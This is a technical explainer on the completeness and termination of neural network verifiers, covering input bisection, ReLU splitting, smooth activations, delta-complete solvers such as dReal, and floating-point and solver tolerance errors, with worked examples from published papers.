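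### How the error shrinks

Write F(B) for the output range that interval arithmetic computes on a box B, and w(B) for the length of the box's longest side. The proof needs a constant L such that

width of F(B) ≤ L·w(B) for every box B inside C.

Such a constant always exists, because a ReLU never widens an interval and a linear layer widens it by at most a fixed factor, the largest sum of absolute weights entering one unit. The product of these factors over the layers is a valid L.

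Now cut the range of each input into N equal pieces, and let w be the longest side of C. Each small box has sides of at most w/N, so F(B) is at most L·w/N wide. It also contains every value that f takes on B. Its lower end is therefore at most L·w/N below the true minimum on B, and its upper end at most L·w/N above the true maximum. Taken over all the boxes, the computed output range is too wide by at most

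2L·w/N.

A verifier that wants a lower bound uses only one end of the range, where the error is at most L·w/N.

The running example of Wang, Pei and colleagues has an input x between 4 and 6 and an input y between 1 and 5. Two ReLUs, active throughout, compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first minus the second, x + 2y. Its true range is 6 to 16, while interval arithmetic gives 0 to 22. With N pieces per input, the computed range becomes 6 − 6/N to 16 + 6/N. Here L = 7 and w = 4, so the theorem bounds the error at each end by 28/N, which is more than four times the actual error. Proving that the output never exceeds 17 takes N = 6, and proving that it never exceeds 16.1 takes N = 60.

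### Counting the boxes

Dividing each of d inputs into N intervals gives N^d boxes, or 36 and 3,600 in the example. For the five inputs of ACAS Xu, N = 100 gives ten billion boxes. For an image of 784 pixels, halving every pixel's range once gives 2⁷⁸⁴. A real search splits only the boxes where the bound is still inconclusive and usually needs far fewer, but the theorem alone supports only the N^d count.

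The formula printed in the ReluVal paper unites only N boxes. It joins the first piece of every input into one box, the second piece of every input into another, and so on. These boxes lie along a diagonal of C and do not cover it. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.5 − max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₂ − x₁),

with both inputs between 0 and 1. For N = 4, each ReLU is at most 1/4 on each of the four diagonal boxes, so interval arithmetic gives f ≥ 0 on all of them. But f(0, 1) = −0.5. A verifier that followed the printed formula would report a false specification as proved.

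The theorem behind the error bound comes from Ramon Moore's work on interval analysis and, like the argument above, takes the union over every combination of pieces. The mistake is in the notation. ReluVal's bisection covers the whole region, and the bound 2L·w/N is correct for the full subdivision, but anyone who reads N as the number of boxes will underestimate the computation required by a factor of N^(d−1). *Interval Analysis*, a library for the proof assistant Isabelle, contains a machine-checked proof that interval splitting converges for Lipschitz functions. Its convergence lemmas concern functions of one real variable, for which N^d = N.

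The constant L describes the interval computation and can be much larger than the Lipschitz constant of the network. The function max(0, x) − max(0, x) from the previous section has a Lipschitz constant of 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two ReLUs as unrelated and returns −h to h on the box from 0 to h, so L is 2. This network still needs small boxes, although Wang, Pei and colleagues expect faster convergence on stable networks, which have low Lipschitz constants.

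ReluVal computes tighter bounds than plain intervals. It carries each quantity through the network as a linear expression in the inputs, and replaces an expression with a number only where an unstable ReLU requires it. In the example with x + 2y, this gives the exact range at once. The symbolic range always lies inside the plain interval, so the same error bound applies.

### Positive, negative and zero margins

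Wang, Pei and colleagues write in their introduction that interval refinement "always converges in finite steps". Their theorem supports this for any accuracy ε > 0 fixed in advance, but not for an error of exactly 0. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) are more exact in *ReluDiff*, where they write that finitely many splits can make the result "arbitrarily accurate". Whether that is enough for a yes-or-no answer depends on the margin m.

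If m is positive, every box with sides no longer than m/L has a lower bound of at least m − L·(m/L) = 0, and the verifier discards it. The search therefore ends if it keeps shrinking every side of every open box.

That proviso is not automatic. ReluVal chooses the input with the largest "smear", which is the width of its range multiplied by a bound on the output's gradient in that direction. Consider

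f(x, y) = max(0, h + 1) − max(0, h + 1) + y + 0.5, where h = max(0, x),

with x between −1 and 1 and y between 0 and 1. The function equals y + 0.5, so the margin is 0.5. The ReLU that computes h is unstable, so the symbolic method knows only that h lies between 0 and 1, and the bound on f is −0.5. In the gradient, however, the two copies of h cancel exactly. The smear of x is 0, the rule always picks y, and no amount of halving y improves the bound at y = 0. A single cut at x = 0 would have proved the specification. ReluVal has a separate check for inputs on which the output is monotone, which may catch a case this simple. A sure remedy is to choose the longest side, which Liu and colleagues give as the rule in the branch-and-bound method of Bunel and colleagues.

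If m is negative, some input x* has f(x*) = m, so no valid bound can discard a box that contains x*. The value of f changes by at most L times the largest change in any input, so every point of a box containing x* with sides shorter than |m|/L is a counterexample. Once bisection produces a box this small around x*, ReluVal's default test of the midpoint finds a counterexample, as would a test of any other point in the box. Input bisection is therefore guaranteed to find a counterexample eventually, while the corner test of β-CROWN lacks this guarantee.

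The search order matters when f touches 0 in one region and is negative in another. A depth-first search that enters the touching region first can keep halving boxes there forever and never reach the negative region. Always choosing the box with the lowest bound avoids this, because bounds near the touching point rise towards 0 while the box containing x* keeps a bound of m or less.

If m = 0, neither argument applies, and the search ends only if the bounds around every minimiser happen to be exact. Nobody knows the margin beforehand, so a long unfinished run may mean a tie, a very small margin of either sign, or a hard instance. ReluVal stops after a preset number of iterations and reports a timeout. Liu and colleagues call every method in their survey terminating, including ReluVal. This is true of a program with such a cap, but the cap leaves some instances undecided.

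### A tie that bisection never settles

The function f(x) = 2·max(0, x) − x equals |x|. On the interval from −1 to 2, its minimum is 0, so the specification f ≥ 0 holds with equality at x = 0. Suppose the verifier bounds the ReLU from below by a line of slope 0 or 1, whichever gives the better bound on each box. On a box from l < 0 to u > 0, slope 0 gives f ≥ −x ≥ −u and slope 1 gives f ≥ x ≥ l. The better bound is therefore −min(u, |l|).

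| Halvings k | Box containing 0 | Better slope | Bound on that box | Part just discarded | Minimum of f there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 2 | 1 | −1 | – | – |
| 1 | −1 to 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.25 to 0.5 | 1 | −0.25 | −1 to −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −0.25 to 0.125 | 0 | −0.125 | 0.125 to 0.5 | 0.125 |

The point 0 always divides its box in the ratio 1 to 2, so no cut lands on it. After k halvings the bound is −2^(−k), so the verifier never proves that f is at least 0. It can prove that f is at least −0.01 at k = 7, where the bound is −0.0078. On the range from −1 to 1, the first cut would land on 0 and the verifier would immediately prove that f is at least 0, so whether the search ends can depend on the input range the user chooses.

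Other methods can find the exact minimum of this function, which is 0. One activation split reduces the function to x on the active side and −x on the inactive side, and solving each leaf exactly gives a minimum of 0 on both. Optimising the slope avoids the split altogether, since a slope of 0.5 gives f ≥ 2·(0.5x) − x = 0 on the whole range.

Better slopes do not help with every tie. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, use a network that computes max(x, y) as x + max(0, y − x), with both inputs between 0 and 1, and ask for a proof that the output never exceeds 1. In the form used here, f = 1 − x − max(0, y − x). The ReLU now enters with a minus sign, so a lower bound on f needs the line above the ReLU, and the bounds l and u on y − x fix that line completely. On any box whose upper corner is (1, 1), the resulting bound is

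−u·|l|/(u + |l|),

which is −s/2 for a square of side s. However a verifier halves x and y, one box always contains the corner (1, 1) and has some width in both directions. On that box y − x takes both signs, the ReLU is unstable and the bound is negative. A linear program with the triangle relaxation gives the same value. Hjort and Rezine, who work through repeated cuts of x, conclude that such tools "have difficulties terminating at all" on networks of this type.

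### Why open boxes gather near a small minimum

In the example with |x|, halving the margin adds only one split, because only one box is open at each depth. With more inputs, many boxes can be open at the same depth. Let f(x, y) = |x − y| on the unit square, with the ReLU applied to x − y and the same two slopes as before. A square of side s on the diagonal has the lower bound −s, and after k rounds of halving both inputs, all 2^k squares along the diagonal are open. If the verifier always halves the longer side, proving f ≥ −0.01 takes 253 splits, compared with 7 for |x|, and proving f ≥ −0.005 takes 509, compared with 8.

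In global optimisation, this is called the cluster problem or cluster effect. *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (2017) describes it as repeated branching in the neighbourhood of the global solution, and credits Du and Kearfott with first studying it, in interval-based branch-and-bound. Its severity depends on how fast the bounds improve. A bounding method has convergence order α if its error on a box of size r is at most c·r^α for some constant c. According to *Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (2020), the number of steps needed to reach accuracy ε is generally polynomial in 1/ε for methods of order 1 and proportional to log(1/ε) for methods of order 2.

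A rough count of the open boxes explains the difference. Suppose that f has a minimum of 0 at a single point and grows like a·t² at distance t from it. A box of size r remains open while f there is below the error c·r^α, which holds out to distance t = √(c·r^α/a). The number of boxes within that distance is about (t/r)^d, which is a constant times r^(d(α/2 − 1)). For α = 1 this number grows like r^(−d/2) as the boxes shrink, and for α = 2 it does not depend on r.

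This analysis applies only partly to ReLU networks. *Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* notes that order 2 typically requires a gradient that changes gradually, but the gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a ReLU switches. In both tie examples the error is proportional to the size of the box, so the order is 1. But a ReLU network also rises in proportion to the distance from its minimisers, and the count for growth of the form a·t gives a constant number of open boxes when α = 1 and the minimiser is a single point. This is why |x| takes little computation. However, the constant is about (c/a)^d, which can be enormous for a slowly rising function of many inputs.

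Ties along a whole line or surface are worse, because every part of that surface needs its own small boxes. The extreme case is a function that is close to 0 everywhere. Paulsen and colleagues built one as a test by subtracting a network from an identical copy of itself, then used existing verifiers to try to prove that the difference stays below a small ε. The margin is exactly ε at every input, so no part of the region is easy, and a verifier can stop splitting a box only when the box is small enough or the symbolic expressions happen to cancel. ReluVal timed out after several hours, although the positive margin guarantees that it would have finished eventually, given exact arithmetic and cuts that shrink every side. Their own tool, ReluDiff, compares the two networks neuron by neuron and finished in less than a second, which suggests that much of the difficulty came from the bounds.

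### Cutting where a ReLU switches

A box that crosses the line x = y is hard for |x − y| only because the ReLU switches inside it. One cut along that line makes the function linear on both sides. Input bisection cannot make this cut because it cuts only parallel to the axes. Liu and colleagues call the two kinds of splitting interval refinement, which halves a box, and constraint refinement, which adds a linear inequality to one part and the opposite inequality to the other.

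If every ReLU in the earlier layers has a fixed state, a ReLU switches state along a hyperplane in the input space, and a verifier can split the region there. Otherwise, the ReLU's input is a piecewise linear function of x, and bound propagation gives only linear lower and upper bounds on it. Splitting where one of these bounds crosses 0 may not fix the ReLU's state on both sides. Ordinary activation splitting avoids this problem by constraining the sign of the ReLU's input directly. Later splits can then make that constraint linear in x by fixing the earlier ReLUs.

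Yin, Chen and colleagues (2022) apply this observation in *Efficient Complete Verification of Neural Networks via Layer-wised Splitting and Refinement*. Their verifier, LayerSAR, always splits on an unstable ReLU in the earliest layer that has one. All ReLUs in earlier layers are already fixed, so the chosen ReLU's lower and upper linear bounds coincide, and the cut fixes its state in both parts. LayerSAR keeps that state from then on. If d ReLUs are unstable after the initial pass, no path in the search tree can have more than d splits.

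At the end of such a path, LayerSAR uses a linear-programming solver to check whether any input satisfying the collected constraints violates the specification. This is the exact leaf solution again, so it also settles ties if the solver is exact. The completeness theorem of Yin and colleagues covers only specifications that hold. By a separate proposition, a pass with no unstable ReLU left always returns true or false, which extends the guarantee to specifications that don't hold.

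They also show what goes wrong without the rule. One input x between −1 and 1 feeds a ReLU s₁ = max(0, x), which feeds s₂ = max(0, 4s₁ − 1), and the verifier must prove s₂ ≥ (4x − 1)/2. The initial linear upper bound on the input of s₂ is 2x + 1. If the verifier splits on s₂ first, it cuts where this bound is 0, at x = −0.5, which makes s₂ inactive on the left but leaves it unstable on the right. It then splits on s₁ at x = 0, but s₂ can still be active or inactive between 0 and 1, so the proof is unfinished after a split on each ReLU. If the verifier splits on s₁ first, it cuts at 0. To the right of 0 the input of s₂ is exactly 4x − 1, so a cut at 0.25 finishes the proof.

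The guarantee limits depth but gives only a weak bound on time, since a tree of depth d can still have 2^d leaves. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, LayerSAR settled all 180 ACAS Xu instances in a total of 188 seconds. Neurify, the verifier they built it on, left five undecided and took 21,443 seconds, counting each timeout as an hour. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the layer rule, because LayerSAR also uses tighter linear bounds on the ReLUs and periodically solves linear programs to shrink the box around the constraints.

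DCut, Hjort and Rezine's verifier, uses a score computed backwards through the network to choose an unstable ReLU from any layer. It then splits the input region into up to three parts: one where the linear lower bound on the ReLU's input is at least 0, one where the upper bound is at most 0, and one between them where the bounds don't determine the ReLU's state. For each part, it rotates the coordinates so that one axis is perpendicular to the cut, and encloses the part in a box in the new coordinates.

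On the network for max(x, y), DCut needs one cut, along x = y. It then records that the ReLU is active and repeats the analysis in the original coordinates, where the output is y. This second analysis is needed for the proof because the rotated box reaches outside the original square, and the output bound on it is still 1.5.

Hjort and Rezine prove soundness and state that termination is not guaranteed in general. A small example shows how the procedure can loop. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let a ReLU in the second layer receive max(0, x) − x/2 − 1/4. The linear bounds that DCut uses place max(0, x) between x/2 and (x + 1)/2, so the input of the second ReLU lies between the constants −1/4 and 1/4. The part where the lower bound is at least 0 and the part where the upper bound is at most 0 are therefore empty. The third part is the whole original region, with no new information about any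 ReLU. If the specification is still undecided and the score selects the same ReLU again, the search repeats this step forever.

Adopting LayerSAR's layer rule would remove the loop, because the middle part would shrink to the hyperplane itself, which the other two parts already contain. This alone would not quite make DCut complete, because once no ReLU is unstable, DCut bounds the remaining linear function over a box that can be larger than the region the cuts define. A linear program over the collected constraints would fix this, and Hjort and Rezine already call a solver to find the edges of each new box.

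In experiments on the ACAS Xu networks, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.53% of instances. In one of these, it finished with 64 proved subproblems, compared with 33,000 for ReluVal. But DCut was faster in only 11.58% of instances, because each cut requires solving linear programs, while halving an interval takes almost no computation.

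## Networks with smooth activations: what can be decided

Every exact method for ReLU networks relies on leaves where f is linear, and smooth activations never produce such leaves. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is curved on every interval, and so are tanh, sine and GeLU (a smooth relative of the ReLU). A verifier can split a sigmoid's input range at a point p, but it gets two shorter curves instead of two lines.

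A network with two sigmoids shows the consequence:

f(x) = σ(x) + σ(−x) − 1, with x between −1 and 1.

The network f(x) = σ(x) + σ(−x) − 1, where σ is the sigmoid, outputs 0 everywhere because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x). A verifier trying to prove f(x) ≥ 0 cannot use this identity if it bounds each sigmoid separately. If it bounds σ(x) on an interval below by a line L(x) and above by a line U(x), then σ(−x) is at least 1 − U(x), and f(x) is at least L(x) − U(x). The two lines cannot coincide because σ is curved between them, so this bound is negative somewhere on every interval and the search never ends. The ReLU network max(0, x) − max(0, x) also outputs 0 everywhere, but splitting at 0 makes both units linear on each side, so the verifier can bound the output exactly.

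Curvature is less of a problem when there is no tie. For example, adding 0.001 to f gives a margin of 0.001. A verifier that repeatedly halves the range of x can then prove the specification with six intervals if it uses the best linear bounds on each, while interval arithmetic needs 512. Interval arithmetic needs more because its convergence order is 1, while that of the linear bounds is 2.

Softmax turns scores y_j into probabilities e^(y_j)/Σe^(y_k). When it is the last layer of a classifier, a verifier checking which label scores highest can drop it, because it preserves the order of the scores. It has to stay when it is inside a transformer or when the specification is about the probabilities themselves. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of such a specification. Each wrong label j has a distance d_j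 from the true one, so that confusing a hamster with a mouse counts for less than confusing it with a lorry, and the expected distance must not exceed a threshold t. This is equivalent to Σ e^(y_j)·(d_j − t) ≤ 0. Even if the network has only ReLUs, this sum of exponentials is still curved on a fully split leaf.

A problem that involves curved functions can still have an exact answer. Qin and colleagues also verify that a learned model of a pendulum never gains energy, which is a quadratic condition on the network's inputs and outputs. For a ReLU network, checking this condition on a fully split leaf is a question about polynomials, and Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide all such questions. Sigmoid, tanh and softmax fall outside Tarski's result because they use the exponential function.

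### GenBaB

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends α,β-CROWN to split on any nonlinear operation. Its method, GenBaB, takes a quantity that feeds a nonlinear operation, with computed bounds l and u, and splits its range at a point p between them. As in β-CROWN, the split conditions enter the bound through multipliers. A quantity may feed several operations, and splitting it tightens the bounds on all of them. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, the cell state feeds both a tanh and a multiplication.

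For a ReLU, p = 0 is the only sensible choice. For other functions, GenBaB chooses the p that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides of the cut. Cutting a ReLU at 0 reduces this area to 0, but no cut does so for a sigmoid. Before verification starts, GenBaB tabulates the best p for a grid of values of l and u, and during verification it looks up the closest entry. Building the table took from 49 seconds for a sigmoid network to 761 seconds for an LSTM.

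GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by estimating how much each candidate would improve the final bound. Recomputing the bound for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB stores linear bounds on each neuron in terms of the network's input during its first pass. Splitting a neuron changes only the lines that bound the operations it feeds. GenBaB recomputes the effect of those lines, which gives a linear expression in that neuron, and then substitutes the stored bounds. An earlier rule by Bunel and colleagues, designed for ReLUs, ignores the remaining linear terms instead of substituting bounds into them.

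Shi and colleagues tested the method on images that plain bound propagation could not verify and for which a gradient-based attack found no counterexample, with a time limit of 300 seconds per image. They also tested it on a benchmark from power-grid planning.

| Network | Instances | Proved without splitting | Proved with GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, 4 layers of 100 | 100 | 4 | 60 |
| GeLU, 4 layers of 100 | 100 | 44 | 82 |
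| Sigmoid, 6 layers of 100 | 100 | 43 | 64 |
| Tanh, 6 layers of 100 | 100 | 6 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 3 | 72 |
| Power-grid planning | 23 | 16 | 22 |

On the sine network, most of the gain came from the choice of neuron. The verifier proved 9 instances when it chose neurons by a generalised version of the older rule and split at the midpoint. The new rule raised this to 56, and adding precomputed split points raised it to 60. On two of the eight networks for handwritten digits, however, GenBaB proved no more instances than the version without splitting. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds there were too loose.

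All 23 instances of the power-grid benchmark are settled, since the attack found a counterexample for the one that remained. Shi and colleagues do not claim that GenBaB is complete in general. Its loop ends when no subproblem is left, in which case the specification holds, or when time runs out. If the specification is false and the attack finds no counterexample, the loop runs until the timeout.

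An idealised version would at least converge. If every smooth operation has an input range at most w wide on a leaf, the lines bounding each operation differ from it by at most a constant times w². An exact linear program over the leaf then gives a bound that falls short of the margin by at most another constant times w². The idealised verifier can therefore prove any specification with a positive margin once the ranges are small enough. However, GenBaB's rule for choosing splits, like ReluVal's, does not force every range to keep shrinking.

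### The exponential function problem

Ties are the only obstacle to an exact algorithm on a bounded region, because a program can compute the margin to any desired accuracy by evaluating f more and more accurately on finer and finer grids. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) links the question of whether any algorithm can also recognise ties in sigmoid networks to a question that Tarski raised in the 1950s. Tarski's exponential function problem is whether an algorithm can decide the truth of every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, subtraction, multiplication, 0, 1, "less than", the exponential function, and the phrases "for all" and "there exists". Isac and colleagues prove that such an algorithm exists if and only if an algorithm can decide every verification query for networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh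 and NLReLU activations, where NLReLU is the function ln(max(0, x) + 1).

One direction is straightforward because the equation (e^x + 1)·y = e^x can replace a sigmoid y = σ(x) in a query, and similar equations can replace tanh and NLReLU. The result is a statement of Tarski's kind.

The other direction has to build multiplication and exponentials out of activations. A query can ask for numbers a and b with σ(a) = x and tanh(b) = x, so it can use the inverses of both functions. For x between 0 and 1,

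σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(x + 1) = ln x,

because σ⁻¹(x) is ln x − ln(1 − x) and 2·tanh⁻¹(x) is ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x). The third term is NLReLU. For x above 1, ln x is simply NLReLU of x − 1. Logarithms then give products of positive numbers, since c = a·b exactly when ln c = ln a + ln b, and signs take care of the rest. With products and logarithms, a query can also express the function e^(1/(1 + x²)). Macintyre and Wilkie had already shown that deciding statements with this function is enough to decide those with the full exponential.

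Tarski's problem was still open when Isac and colleagues published in 2023. A positive answer would make verification decidable for all four activations. Macintyre and Wilkie proved that the answer is positive if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true.

A negative answer would imply less about ordinary sigmoid networks. The second direction needs NLReLU, which few networks use and which Isac and colleagues hope to remove in later work. The second direction also uses variables that range over all real numbers, whereas C is bounded. Finally, the theorem is about networks of any depth, and Isac and colleagues cite an earlier proof that verification is decidable for sigmoidal networks with a single hidden layer.

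Their second theorem connects verification with reachability, the task of finding the range of a network's output. Given a network and a specification built from linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not", they add a few neurons and one extra input e, with 0 < e ≤ 1. The new network can reach an output of 0 or more exactly when the original query has a solution. The extra input is needed for strict inequalities, since f(x) < 0 holds exactly when −e − f(x) ≥ 0 for some positive e.

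Deciding reachability up to a fixed error is NP-complete for sigmoid networks, as exact verification is for ReLU networks. On a tie, however, −e − f(x) gets arbitrarily close to 0 without reaching it, and an approximate answer cannot distinguish this from a real counterexample.

Sine is worse in principle because adding it to real arithmetic makes even statements of the form "there exist numbers such that" undecidable, as Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) recall in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*. The usual proof defines the integers as zeros of a sine function, so it needs unbounded variables and does not carry over directly to a sine network whose inputs are restricted to a box.

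### Answers up to δ

Gao and colleagues respond by changing the question. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, consider constraints on bounded variables, each written as an equation g = 0. The δ-weakening replaces every equation with |g| ≤ δ, for some δ > 0 that the user chooses. A procedure is δ-complete if it always stops with one of two correct answers:

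- "unsat": the original constraints have no solution.
- "δ-sat": the δ-weakened constraints have a solution.

Sometimes both are true, and the procedure may then return either.

In verification, the constraint describes a counterexample, f(x) < 0. To turn it into an equation, Gao and colleagues add a variable v > 0 and write f(x) + v = 0. Weakening this to |f(x) + v| ≤ δ allows any x with f(x) < δ. "Unsat" therefore proves the specification, while "δ-sat" establishes only that the margin is below δ. The permitted answers for three margins are:

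| Margin | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | either | "unsat" |
| 0 | either | either |
| −0.001 | "δ-sat" | "δ-sat" |

Gao and colleagues prove that a δ-complete procedure exists by describing one. Adapted to a single inequality, it has four steps.

1. Choose a grid so fine that f changes by less than δ/4 between any input and the nearest grid point.
2. Compute f at every grid point with an error below δ/8.
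3. If any computed value is below δ/2, answer "δ-sat". The true value there is below 5δ/8.
4. Otherwise, answer "unsat". The true value at every grid point is at least 3δ/8, so f is at least δ/8 everywhere.

For any network with a margin of 0.001, the answer depends on δ. With δ = 0.01, the grid point nearest the minimum has a true value below 0.0035 and a computed value below δ/2 = 0.005, so the procedure answers "δ-sat". With δ = 0.0001, every computed value is above 0.0009, far more than δ/2 = 0.00005, so it answers "unsat", which proves the specification. On a tie, it answers "δ-sat" for every δ.

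The smaller δ requires a finer grid. If f changes no faster than its inputs and each input has a range of length 1, the number of steps per input grows from 400 to 40,000. With five inputs, the grid grows from about 10¹³ points to about 10²³.

### How dReal searches

dReal, a solver that Gao developed with Soonho Kong and Clarke, uses a form of branch-and-bound instead of a grid. It computes the range of each constraint on a box by interval arithmetic, cuts away parts that cannot contain a solution, and halves what remains. When a surviving box is smaller than a preset size, the solver returns "δ-sat".

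Gao and colleagues state that such a search is δ-complete, for a suitable box size, exactly when its pruning step meets three conditions. The step must never enlarge a box, never discard a solution, and keep a box only if the computed range of every constraint on it includes 0. The theorem also needs the computed ranges to shrink with the boxes. Otherwise, a method could compute the range −1,000,000 to 1,000,000 for every box, and the search would return "δ-sat" even for a constraint g = 0 where g is 5 everywhere. Ordinary interval arithmetic meets this condition for the same reason that input bisection converges.

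Suppose the search is run on the two-sigmoid network with 0.001 added, and that it only halves boxes and discards those on which interval arithmetic gives f ≥ 0. With δ = 0.01, it can stop at a box narrower than 0.02. After seven halvings it reaches a box 1/64 wide that it cannot discard, and it returns "δ-sat". With δ = 0.0001, it keeps halving, discards all 512 boxes of width 1/256, and returns "unsat".

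Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, ran dReal on a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marker. A second network generates the 16×16-pixel camera image from the car's distance and angle, so the combined network has only two inputs. The specification requires the estimate to be within 0.25 metres of the true distance. They divided the input region into 400 cells and ran dReal on each one. It proved the specification on 218 cells, found a counterexample in each of 56, and left the other 126 undecided. The whole grid took 208 hours.

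Serrano and colleagues note that a user can rerun dReal on an undecided cell with a smaller δ, but no sequence of reruns is guaranteed to end with an answer. They report one verdict per cell, so their counts do not show how many of the 126 a smaller δ would settle. By definition, dReal must return "unsat" for any cell with a positive margin once δ is no larger than the margin, given enough time. It may return "δ-sat" every time for a cell with a margin of 0.

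Time is a limit on such reruns. *LinSyn* (2022) uses dReal for a smaller task, checking that a proposed line lies above or below an activation function. A smaller δ allows a tighter line but generally takes longer to check, and the method uses δ = 10⁻⁷.

### Whether exact completeness is the right demand

Gao and colleagues argue that users of numerical solvers should stop asking for completeness in the usual sense, which they say "can never be met in this context". They also make the practical argument that a system is hardly safe if a change of δ would make it unsafe, so "δ-sat" is a useful warning whether or not a true counterexample exists. Trained weights are rarely exact enough for a margin of exactly 0 to be meaningful, and a designer who learns that the margin is below 0.0001 may want to change the network anyway.

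This guarantee is enough for some uses. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020) trains a controller together with a Lyapunov function, which certifies that the controlled system is stable, and uses dReal to search for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions. A false counterexample is harmless because it is simply added to the training data, and the final "unsat" is a proof for any value of δ. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) treats false counterexamples in the same way. *LinSyn* avoids them by shifting its linear bound by δ, which loosens the bound very slightly but leaves enough margin for dReal to prove it.

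A user with a fixed network and a fixed specification has no such freedom. A "δ-sat" answer near the boundary may leave this user's question undecided, because it provides neither a proof nor an input on which the network fails. The argument from small perturbations also depends on δ being small in some meaningful unit. In the lane-marker study the output is in metres, and if the constraint compares the error directly with 0.25, "δ-sat" with δ = 0.01 means that some error exceeds 0.24 metres, which may be worth knowing. A difference between two classifier scores, however, has no natural unit. Multiplying f by 1,000 leaves the specification unchanged but raises a margin of 0.001 to 1, and δ = 0.01 is then small enough to force "unsat".

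The solver's answer can also depend on how the user writes down the network, because δ loosens each equation separately. Suppose a network computes s = σ(x) and then y = 100s. If the user writes the output as the single expression 100σ(x), it is exact, and δ affects only the final comparison. With two equations, each may be off by δ, so y can differ from its true value by up to 101δ. For δ = 0.0001 that is 0.0101, about ten times a margin of 0.001, and the solver may return "δ-sat" for a specification it would have had to prove with the single expression.

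## Rounding errors and solver tolerances

The completeness theorem for activation splitting assumes that linear programs are solved exactly, and the convergence theorem for input bisection assumes that boxes can shrink without limit. Most verifiers meet neither assumption because they compute with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant binary digits (24 in the common 32-bit format and 53 in the 64-bit format). The computer rounds the result of each operation to fit.

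Exact arithmetic with fractions would avoid rounding errors, but it is slow. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, write that the solvers inside neural network verifiers use floating-point arithmetic for efficiency. Exact or safely rounded versions of some solvers existed, but they performed poorly and nobody had applied them to neural networks. Jia and Rinard also cite benchmarks on which Reluplex and MIPVerify, another complete verifier, occasionally gave wrong answers.

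### What a solver accepts as a solution

MIPVerify turns the whole verification problem into a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers. In the usual encoding, each unstable ReLU with input z between l < 0 and u > 0 and output y gets a variable s that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·s, y ≤ z − l(1 − s).

If s = 0, the ReLU is inactive and the third constraint forces y down to 0. If s = 1, it is active and the fourth forces y down to z. The solver runs its own branch-and-bound search over the values of s.

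MIPVerify uses the commercial solver Gurobi. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, the solver has to accept slightly violated constraints because of round-off. It has three main tolerances:

| Tolerance | What the solver accepts | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | A constraint a·x ≤ b for which a·x exceeds b by at most the tolerance | 10⁻⁶ |
| Integrality | A whole-number variable that is within the tolerance of a whole number | 10⁻⁵ |
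| Optimality | A solution that moving any single variable off its limit would improve only at a rate below the tolerance | 10⁻⁶ |

The rate in the last row is called the reduced cost, and Gurobi's *OptimalityTol* sets the tolerance for it. Users can change these values, but they cannot make the solver exact. Gurobi's *Parameter Reference* lists a range of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻² for the feasibility tolerance, so users cannot set it to 0.

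The tolerances are absolute, so their effect depends on the size of the numbers in the problem. Suppose u = 1000 and the solver finds s = 0.00001. It accepts this value as 0, and the constraint y ≤ u·s then allows the "inactive" ReLU to output 0.01. This is enough to produce a false counterexample for

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x) + 0.005, with x between −1000 and 1000.

The true value of f is 0.005 everywhere. But at x = −5, the solver can set the first ReLU's output to 0 and the second's to 0.01, which satisfies all the constraints within the tolerances and gives f = −0.005. Gurobi does not specifically search for such solutions, so the false alarm may or may not occur in a given run.

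Tighter bounds on the ReLU's input reduce the error. With u = 10, the same value of s allows an output of only 0.0001. Activation splitting with a linear program at each leaf avoids integrality errors because the verifier fixes each ReLU's state, leaving no integer variables.

Feasibility errors remain, and the layers of a network can magnify them when their weights are large. Gurobi's guide shows the same effect in a chain of six constraints in which each quantity is ten times the next. The last quantity must be at least 0, so the first must be too. But if the solver accepts −0.000001 for the last one, the first can be −1.

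### False alarms and false proofs

Loosening constraints enlarges the set over which the solver minimises f, so it can make the computed minimum too low but not too high. The usual result is a false alarm or a leaf that the verifier cannot discard. For example, a solver with a feasibility tolerance may return −0.000001 instead of 0 on the active leaf of the tie |x| from the section on input splitting.

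Evaluating the network at the input the solver returns can expose a false alarm, but it does not prove the specification. A mixed-integer solver that accepts a false minimum of −0.005 may prune another part of the search whose true minimum is −0.003. That part would contain a real counterexample, so after a false alarm the verifier should answer "unknown" rather than "holds".

The optimality tolerance can cause the opposite error. Let f(x) = 0.0001 − 0.0000005x, with x between 0 and 1000. At x = 0, increasing x lowers f at a rate of 0.0000005, which is below the default tolerance of 0.000001. The solver may therefore stop there and report a minimum of 0.0001. The true minimum is −0.0004, at x = 1000, so a verifier that relies on the reported value gives a false proof.

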